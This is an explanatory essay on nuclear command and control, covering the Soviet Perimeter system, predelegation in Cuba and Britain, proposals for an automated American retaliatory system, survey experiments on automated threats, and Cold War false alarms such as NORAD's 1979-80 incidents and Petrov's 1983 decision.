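Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired Soviet general, had already given a similar account to the American researcher John Hines in December 1992. Korobushin had once been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that runs Russia's land-based missiles. He said the system would launch all remaining missiles even if every command centre and leader were gone, and that nobody would need to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that it was switched off and was for use only in a crisis.

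Nine months later Hines put the question to Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who had designed the automatic trigger and its sensors with his subordinates. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records Surikov's answer that the head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry both approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

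If Surikov is right, Korobushin told Hines that the automatic trigger existed even though he had stopped it himself. Korobushin may have been describing the design as though it were the finished system, or he may have wanted to impress an American. The record of what he said comes from notes of a conversation that lasted about an hour, and the notes may have missed qualifications he made.

Other witnesses disagreed too. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report that General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the military had explored automatic systems but stopped work on them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger, to be activated only in a crisis.

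The best evidence that Perimeter had no automatic trigger is a 1985 document published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis after notifying the adversary. If Perimeter went on duty that January with an automatic trigger, it is hard to see why the official in charge of the arms industry would still have been asking for one.

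*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the original plan for Perimeter, which the designers rejected. Leaders would have activated the system early, and if no order to stop arrived within a set period, the command rockets would have launched automatically. The people who decided on deployment considered the chance that nobody would be able to stop the process, and by all indications they never fielded that version.

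This fits the later accounts of Yarynich and Hoffman, who said that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic system but rejected it, and that officers in the bunker kept the final decision. These accounts are not independent, because Hoffman relied heavily on Yarynich, and Podvig cites Yarynich's book for much of the launch procedure. Podvig adds party documents, which he reads as showing that the automatic mode lacked support among the leadership and never operated.

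Podvig also suggests how Blair might have gone wrong. In a discussion below Podvig's 2006 post, a reader quoted Blair's later description of rockets launching the Russian missile force "without human intervention". Podvig replied that individual missiles could launch without their local crews, but that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. Blair's sources could therefore have been right that the launch was automated, while he or they mistakenly extended this to the decision to retaliate.

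The evidence favours the view that officers in the bunker would have decided whether to launch, but it doesn't establish how free they were to choose. Podvig considers their degree of autonomy unknown. They would have had a list of conditions, a dead line to Moscow, signs of nuclear explosions and years of training in what to do next. When Thompson (2009), a journalist who wrote about Perimeter for Wired, asked Yarynich whether he would have pushed the button, Yarynich could not say. His uncertainty suggests that the choice was real, but it also means that Soviet leaders couldn't have known what their system would do.

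The Soviets gave the choice of whether to strike to people with less standing than the American Authorizing Commanders. Thompson notes that the person on duty in the bunker might have been a high official sent there for the crisis or a junior officer in his twenties.

Much less is known about Perimeter's present condition. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. According to a description of Russia's modern command system by the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), a dedicated centre in Moscow manages nuclear weapons, acting on the decision of the country's top political and military leaders.

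Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably survived from Soviet times, with Perimeter as one of several backup channels. But Russian doctrine has become more permissive on paper. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use once Russia had reliable data about a ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Russia could therefore fire on warning alone, before any explosion, although Podvig points out that the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

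### Did Perimeter give leaders time to wait?

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint on the Soviet leadership. He argued that when radar shows what may be an attack, a general secretary without Perimeter has a strong reason to launch at once, because he might die while waiting for confirmation. Perimeter lets the leadership switch the system on and wait, because someone will still retaliate if the attack is real and kills them. If the alarm is false, no bombs fall and the system does not lead to a launch.

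The more likely Perimeter is to retaliate, the surer a leader must be that an alarm is real before launching at once looks better than waiting. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the alarm is real, *W* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *L* the loss, as the leader sees it, if a real attack goes unanswered. Without Perimeter, launching at once looks better only if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If Perimeter would succeed in retaliating with probability *r*, the expected loss from waiting during a real attack falls to (1 − *r*)*L*, and the threshold rises to *W*/(*W* + (1 − *r*)*L*). For a leader who weighs the two harms equally, a system that works nine times in ten raises the threshold from 50% to about 91%.

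This is a good argument, and it applies to any retaliatory force that can survive an attack, not just Perimeter. But it depends on leaders believing the system would work. Surikov told Hines that truly knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their communications, launch systems and missiles to survive an attack, and that the basic Soviet posture was therefore to strike first once an attack seemed imminent. For a leader with these doubts, *r* is close to zero, so Perimeter makes almost no difference.

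Podvig disagrees with Surikov about the Soviet posture. In his account, the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces, and it was under little pressure to use its missiles before losing them because it needed few to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If leaders thought this way, they already had good reasons to wait, and Perimeter added some confidence that the order to launch would get through.

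The argument also covers only one motive for launching early, the wish to make sure of revenge. A leader may instead want to fire first to destroy enemy missiles on the ground and save lives at home, and a guarantee of retaliation does not reduce that temptation.

Switching the system on also carries a risk. Podvig thinks leaders would not have found it especially hard to send the preliminary command, because it isn't a launch order. Yarynich's argument depends on this, since leaders must be willing to use Perimeter to buy time. But the easier it is to activate, the more often it will be active. Restricting activation to crises may not limit it much either. Kataev recalled that officials in his department regarded the whole of the early 1980s as a pre-war period.

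Once Perimeter was active, the danger was a small attack. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single nuclear explosion, which they would presumably have taken for an accident. Officers who had lost contact with Moscow would not have known of that decision. If one weapon exploded on Soviet soil while communications were down for some other reason, every condition on their list could have been met, and the command rockets would have sent the launch order to the entire surviving missile force. Furtherance had much the same flaw until 1968.

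Perimeter probably reduced the danger of a hasty launch by a frightened leader but added a smaller danger of a mistaken launch by isolated officers. Whether that was a good trade depends on how often leaders would otherwise have fired too soon, and the record doesn't contain enough evidence to tell. The best-known Soviet false alarm, which Stanislav Petrov dealt with in September 1983, came more than a year before the system went on duty. No public account describes a leader who switched Perimeter on in a real emergency and then waited.

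### Who could fire from Cuba?

Two decades earlier, the Soviet Union may have come close to American-style predelegation. In 1962 it sent General Issa Pliyev to Cuba with more than 40,000 troops, the medium-range missiles that set off the crisis, and nearly 100 warheads for shorter-range weapons. American officials planning an invasion did not know those smaller warheads were there.

General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the operation, said at a conference in Havana in 1992 that Nikita Khrushchev had authorised Pliyev to use short-range nuclear rockets against an invasion if Pliyev lost contact with Moscow. According to Gribkov, Khrushchev gave this permission orally, before Pliyev left for Cuba. The Defence Ministry drafted a written version in September 1962, but the minister never signed it.

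The orders Moscow did send withheld nuclear authority from Pliyev. On 22 October, as the crisis became public, it told him to prepare to repel an attack with everything except his nuclear weapons. Five days later it expressly forbade him to use any of them without its approval. If an oral permission ever existed, Khrushchev's government withdrew it when the danger became real. A careful leader should do that, but it worked only because Moscow could still reach Pliyev, and the permission was meant for a time when it couldn't.

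Pliyev's orders were also the main restraint on his using nuclear weapons. Podvig notes that Soviet weapons did not yet have locks like the American permissive action links. Officers from a separate unit that stored the warheads would have had to hand them over, but the weapons could be used without a code from Moscow. In an invasion, with troops under fire and radio contact lost, a great deal would have depended on how two or three officers understood their instructions.

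Korobushin told Hines that in later Soviet practice, if conventional forces were about to overrun missile silos, the standard procedure was to destroy the missiles rather than launch them, and that crews had mines ready to do so. American instructions in the 1960s relaxed a commander's duty to call the president in a similar situation. The Soviet rule gave up the weapons but left Moscow to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

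### Britain, Pakistan and North Korea

Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, sorts states, as Narang does, by when they give commanders the ability to fire. Under delegative control, commanders can fire even in peacetime, and the main danger is accidental or unauthorised use. Under conditional control, leaders withhold that ability in peacetime and hand it over early in a crisis, which risks unintended escalation. Under assertive control, leaders wait until late in a crisis and accept a greater risk of decapitation.

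| Arrangement | When the people on the spot can fire | Closest type | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces in Cuba, 1962 | Once they have the warheads, which were already on the island | Delegative | An invasion and loss of contact, if Gribkov was right |
| Perimeter | Once leaders send the preliminary command | Conditional | Nuclear explosions and loss of the leadership |
| British submarines | At any time on patrol | Delegative | Destruction of the government |
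| Pakistan's short-range missiles | Probably early in a crisis | Conditional | An order from the national command, by official account |
| North Korea | Unknown | Unclear | An attack that endangers the command system |

A new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The commander reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister's known options are to tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

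Britain's submarine crews can fire without a code from London, which makes Britain delegative by Arceneaux's definition. But the letters avoid two faults of the American arrangement. Each prime minister writes new instructions instead of inheriting a predecessor's, and so has to think about the question personally. A submarine hidden at sea can also wait days to find out what has happened, while a bomber base under attack has only minutes. Nobody reviews what the prime minister writes, however, so a bad instruction would be discovered only when a commander opened the letter.

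Arceneaux expects states to choose conditional control when they face both a stronger neighbouring army and domestic threats to the government. Pakistan fits this description. India has much larger conventional forces, and Pakistan's generals have overthrown its civilian governments several times. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, meant to stop an Indian armoured advance. Pakistani officials insist that the national command would keep control of it.

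The Nasr's short range makes that difficult. To be useful, a battery has to move close to the front before the fighting reaches it, and the government must then either give it the ability to fire or risk losing the weapons unused. Arceneaux warns that India could mistake these preparations for an attack. Handing over control would also give the army more influence just when political leaders most need to restrain it. France deliberately accepted this kind of risk during the Cold War. It gave its First Army the ability to use tactical nuclear weapons so that the Soviet Union would not count on winning even a limited conventional war.

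North Korea has been the most explicit in public about its plans. A law of September 2022 puts the country's nuclear forces under the sole command of Kim Jong Un and requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify whether an officer or a machine would start the strike. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built anything like Perimeter, and officers with sealed orders could carry out the strike without such a system.

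North Korea's trigger is much looser than the Soviet one. Perimeter's officers could launch only if they had evidence of nuclear explosions and had lost their leaders. The North Korean law requires only that an attack, nuclear or not, put the command system in danger. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership with conventional missiles in a war. A raid on a headquarters, or a strike on a communications site that North Korean officers mistook for such a raid, could meet the condition while Kim was still alive and able to decide.

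## Does automating retaliation make a threat more credible?

North Korea published its threat of an automatic strike, presumably because it wanted its enemies to believe it. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out usually invites destruction in return. Even after a nuclear attack, retaliating would not save the people already killed, so an attacker might hope that the survivors would choose not to. The best strategic argument for handing a launch decision to a machine is that it removes a leader's chance to reconsider.

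### Winning by giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the reasoning during the Cold War. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea had come to him in graduate school: power over an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 book chapter by Schelling, gives the example of an army with a bridge behind it. The enemy may keep advancing because it expects the army to retreat. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to work out what the soldiers will do when they can't run away.

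The usual model for this is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here A and B are states in a dispute, and the first number in each box is A's payoff.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose B stands firm and waits. A can yield and lose 1, or stand firm and lose 10, so A yields. B can see this in advance and ignores A's threats. Now suppose A first destroys its own ability to yield, and B sees it happen. B can now yield and lose 1, or stand firm and lose 10, so B yields. A gains 1 instead of losing 1 because it gave up the option to yield. But if both sides give up that option at the same moment, both lose 10 and neither can prevent it.

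B can have good reason to yield without being certain that A has given up the choice. If B puts the chance at *c*, standing firm is worth −10*c* + (1 − *c*), because A will yield if it was bluffing. Yielding is worth −1, so B should yield once *c* is above 2/11, or about 18%. If a collision is worth −10,000, which is closer to nuclear war, a chance of about 0.02% is enough.

Suppose A's machine has a chance *e* of firing by mistake even though B has yielded. If a collision has a payoff of −10,000, A's expected gain is 1 − 10,001*e*, so A would do better with a draw unless *e* is below about 0.01%. When the war would be worse, a less credible threat is enough to make B yield, but the machine must also be less likely to fire by mistake for A to gain from using it.

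Leaders can also bind themselves by handing the decision to someone bolder. Schelling thought this partly motivated proposals in the 1964 presidential campaign to give field commanders nuclear authority. Some French writers suggested putting France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. But a general can also decide not to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that older ways of making nuclear threats believable all leave somebody who must choose to launch, whereas a computer has no fear of retaliation and takes it into account only if its designers program it to.

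This argument supports using a simple machine, because an AI system that could judge whether a launch still made sense might decide not to retaliate, and automation is supposed to remove that possibility.

Schelling accepted the logic but doubted that the United States could use it. He wrote that it would not be crazy to arrange things so that the country had to carry out its threat, provided the Soviets understood this and could control themselves. But it would be hard to make them believe it, because they would expect Washington to reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance". In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling didn't think a government that had to appear responsible could rely on performances like this.

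### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States should build an automated system of its own, mainly because new weapons are cutting the 15 to 30 minutes of warning that Cold War missiles allowed. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or faster, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Other new cruise missiles are hard to detect. If an enemy came to believe that the president could not respond in time, deterrence would weaken.

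Under their proposal, the president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces. They also considered three alternatives:

- building forces that could absorb a surprise attack, such as missiles moved by road and rail;
- striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming;
- placing missiles close to adversaries, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate.

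Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on the AI option, and they admitted that software cannot learn nuclear war the way it learned the board game Go, by playing it repeatedly.

In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), Lowther and McGiffin described a plan in which a newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary. This is more limited than giving AI "control over the launch button", which is how the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) summarised the plan.

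This has one clear advantage over Furtherance, which Johnson approved largely because his predecessors had. Each president would have to think about the choices personally, as a British prime minister does when writing to submarine commanders. In the automatic mode, however, software would judge whether an attack was under way, decide which of the president's scenarios it most resembled and authorise the response. That makes it hard to accept Lowther and McGiffin's claim that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority.

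The proposed system would guard against error by using several algorithms of different designs, which must all agree before an assessment goes forward. If they disagree, a person steps in. This is a sensible precaution, but an attacker who could confuse one algorithm would bring back the delay that the system was supposed to avoid.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes that warning time has shrunk much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glide weapon launched by a missile, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so leaders would have more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines are a real danger, but have been one for decades.

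The best reply to Lowther and McGiffin is that even a successful strike on Washington would leave American missile submarines at sea. If the submarines survive, the president doesn't have to launch within six minutes, and the country needs only a reliable way to send an order afterwards. O'Brien suggests three measures that don't require software to decide on a launch: mobile command posts, British-style letters on submarines, and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, which would give a president hours more to think.

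The reply depends on the submarines staying hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion between two former American arms control officials, Chris McGuire said the United States could not count on that for even the next five to ten years, because AI is good at picking faint signals out of noise. Pranay Vaddi didn't think such detection was close. If McGuire is right, the problem is more serious, but the United States could respond with mobile missiles, the first of Lowther and McGiffin's own alternatives.

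The other main objection is that nobody can undo a mistaken launch. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Unlike a city hit by a nuclear weapon, the market recovered. O'Brien adds that the system's data would be worst when accuracy mattered most. An adversary could feed false information to American sensors before a crisis, and conventional fighting could then destroy the satellites and communications that carried the remaining data. A Go program, by contrast, always has complete information about the board.

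### Why Russia might want one more

McGuire thinks automation would bring the United States "substantial risk for minimal benefit", but that Russia might have good reason to prefer it. Americans are fairly confident that their forces would carry out a president's order. McGuire thinks Russian leaders trust their people less and doubt that the chain of command would work after a decapitation strike. According to Vaddi, the United States also has the quietest submarines, which makes its reserve safer.

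This is plausible, but the Soviet record only partly supports it. McGuire described Russia as already having an automated decision system. Soviet leaders had the same worries, but they apparently left Perimeter's final decision to officers.

### The Estonia experiments

No government is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in a real crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on people in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

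In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, and Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants in both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those given the second version read that it had also confirmed the automated system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line and gave their views on whether Britain should help to cross it.

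| Date | Participants | Wording about who finally decides | Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Included | Up 12.3 percentage points | Down |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Left out | Up | Down, but not statistically significant |
| October 2024 | 117 MPs | Left out | No significant change | Down about 9 percentage points |

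In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the others. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could help Russia, because a frightened opponent may back down sooner.

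They had also expected automation to backfire on Russia by making the British public feel more threatened and more supportive of military spending. Automation had no significant effect on either, possibly because a nuclear threat already alarmed people so much without it.

For the second study, the researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might well have an override. Automation still made the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an increase of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, probably from this study. But the effect on willingness to back down was no longer clear. Automation can therefore make a threat more believable without reliably changing what people want their government to do.

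The MPs read both versions, in random order, with the second study's wording. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reports that their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was nearly the same without automation (38.5%) as with it (39.1%). They also did not think an accident significantly more likely with automation. Yet the share willing to cross Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven of the 117 MPs.

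Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred the safer course. Or they may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite when they explained to voters why Britain had abandoned Estonia. The study didn't test either. If the second is correct, automation gave the MPs a better excuse to back down but didn't make the threat more believable.

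The MPs first read a public warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. An explicit nuclear threat raised this estimate by about four points, and automating that threat added less than one point more.

Schwartz and Horowitz reasonably describe their survey effects as "meaningful but modest", but whether they would carry over to a crisis is much less certain. Survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. A prime minister would have advisers, allies and perhaps a private line to Moscow, and could look for ways to help Estonia without setting off the Russian system. The MPs' answers are closer to a leader's than the public's are, but few MPs would take part in the decision.

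The surveys also covered only the people receiving the threat. They can't show whether Putin or anyone else would give up control of a nuclear weapon, and Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would not. The scenario, in which Russia used a nuclear threat to protect a conquest, is also very different from the one that worries Lowther and McGiffin, who want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. A threat to retaliate for such an attack is already much easier to believe, so automating it would probably add less credibility.

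### The other side has to know

The survey participants learned from British and American intelligence that the Russian system was on. Real leaders would find this very hard to verify. A government is unlikely to show an adversary its launch software, since the adversary might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to claim to have systems they don't. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate its system or stake its leader's reputation on a public announcement, and that spies might confirm the claim.

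A test launch can show that a system works, but not that its owners have no way to switch it off. A sensible government would want an override to stop a mistaken launch, and its opponents would know that. They could then expect it to use the override instead of retaliating, just as Schelling's Soviets would have expected one more chance.

A threat can deter an enemy who has some doubt about it, as the game of chicken shows, but not one who has never heard of it. Perimeter had probably been on duty for about eight years when Blair described it in the New York Times, and by then the Soviet Union had collapsed. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States became aware of the system and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. They give no date for this. If they are right, learning about Perimeter changed American policy just as Soviet leaders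 should have wanted, yet those leaders had kept the system secret. Until Washington found out, Perimeter could not deter an American attack, the same weakness that Eisenhower's secret instructions had against a Soviet one.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders the confidence to wait during an alarm. It could do that in secret, because only those leaders had to know about it. The fully automatic system that Belyakov was still asking for in 1985 would have fit Schelling's argument much better, because the plan was to notify the adversary before switching it on.

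## When did people catch a false nuclear alarm, and what made that possible?

A machine that retaliates automatically has to act on its warning data, and Cold War warning data were often wrong. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, ran the American warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which NORAD officers evaluated a possible threat to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980.

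Officers usually dismissed these detections quickly. If they couldn't, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people. The level above that, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

### Space junk, test data and a 46-cent chip

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard NORAD repeating on the phone that it had "high confidence in the system". One of three West Coast radars showed a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, and there were four or five minutes left. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. The officer considered doing so but held back,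 because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The radar had detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and misidentified it as a missile. A rule based on the radar's reported confidence would have woken Brzezinski because of this debris. Odom added that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

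Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated attack meant for testing NORAD's computers appeared on the live warning displays. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and its staff could not immediately tell that they were fake. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Carter that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. These officers had direct lines from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. The conference rejected the warning in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's own assessment took eight. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but the president was not aboard.

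Newspapers blamed the false alarm on someone loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test data moved to the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The memo is probably better evidence, since Brown wrote it within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the commands' reports, but he had reason to reassure the president.

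The best-known story about that alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recalled Brzezinski's account of being woken at 3 a.m. with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November, but the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better.

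At 2:26 a.m. Washington time that night, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then 200. Within two minutes the command's bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records 2,020 missiles on the same display four minutes later. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes and then showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

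Officers doubted the warning from the start because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip was turning some of the zeros into 2s.

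The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had already started that procedure. Engineers then installed an automatic check for the error. The check missed the error when it recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again before officers dismissed the warning. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. His new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first.

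Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments can be right, since many more steps remained between starting the bombers' engines and attacking, but a faulty chip had twice led crews to prepare for takeoff. Nobody could be sure how Soviet officers would interpret those preparations. When journalists asked whether one side's false alert might set off the other's, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

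### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system showed one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that protocol required a decision based on the computer's readouts. He decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and reported a malfunction to army headquarters.

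Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real American attack to be massive, and he didn't trust the satellites, which had joined the warning system only that year. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and other operators told him they had seen no missiles.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This could hardly have helped in the first five minutes, because the radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. Until then, the screens would also have been empty in a real attack.

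His argument about numbers was also weaker than its fame suggests. Soviet leaders feared a strike on Moscow that might have used only a few missiles. If the fault had produced 200 false launches, as the one at NORAD did, the same argument would have supported the alarm. Petrov was right to doubt the satellites, but he reached the right answer partly because the false alarm showed so few missiles.

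*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up this way only near the equinox. The next year the Soviet Union apparently stationed a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

Petrov more likely prevented a dangerous alert than a nuclear war. The warning had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and officers at several levels above him would have examined it. Under the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, a warning could at most have led to the preliminary command, and a launch would still have had to wait for nuclear explosions. This takes nothing away from Petrov's decision, because he could not have known how his superiors would react.

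### Submarine B-59

In the most dangerous case, which involved no warning computer, American destroyer crews near Cuba dropped small explosive charges on 27 October 1962 to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the submarine's crew apparently never received the message. They had lost contact with Moscow, the air was stiflingly hot and the batteries were running down.

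Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Savitsky then talked to Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and to the political officer, and decided to surface.

*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) repeats the simpler popular version, in which one of three officers refused to fire. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and made the decision himself after consulting the other two officers. Another submarine captain on the same mission doubted that Savitsky had ever given the order. Arkhipov said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired warning bursts close by and the captain could have mistaken them for an attack.

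If Orlov is right, B-59 was very different from the alarms at NORAD. The officers had no second sensor, and the explosions were real. Someone could have reasoned that destroyers trying to sink the submarine would be unlikely to keep missing, but the witnesses don't agree on what anyone argued. The crew did have some time, a senior officer who was on that submarine largely by chance, and a humiliating but safe alternative to firing.

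### Why one alarm is weak evidence

An alarm from a sensor that is wrong only one day in a thousand still deserves doubt, because a nuclear attack is far rarer than that. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one in every 274 years, and that the sensors never miss one. If *a* is the daily chance of an attack and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is about *a*/(*a* + *f*). The table shows what to expect over ten million days.

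| What officers see | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 100 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Alarms from two fully independent sensors | 100 | 10 | About 91% |
| Alarms from two sensors that share a fault on 1 day in 10,000 | 100 | 1,010 | About 9% |

Adding a second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. Even a rare shared fault removes most of the benefit, because it causes far more double alarms than coincidence does. In June 1980, the command posts' screens all received NORAD's processed data through the same faulty equipment, so an alarm on several screens was hardly better evidence than an alarm on one. A second Soviet satellite at the same angle as the first could have picked up the same reflections, so the new one needed a different view.

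NORAD's actual record was worse than the example. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, none of which involved a real attack. If the chance of a real attack was the same as in the example, the probability that such a conference was responding to one would have been about 1 in 700.

A sensor that detects nothing can be just as informative. If a second sensor that detects 99 out of 100 real attacks shows nothing, the chance that the first sensor's alarm is real falls from 1% to about 0.01%. This works only if the second sensor should have detected the attack by then, which was not true of Petrov's radars. In June 1978, an alarm came from one of the last radars in the American warning sequence, so earlier sensors should already have detected any attack. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning (*Daily Report Item*, 1978), and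 NORAD found a computer mistake within seven minutes.

### RYAN and the danger of expecting an attack

The calculation also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, and people can get this badly wrong. If leaders believe the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, alarms from the same single sensor will seem right half the time instead of 1% of the time.

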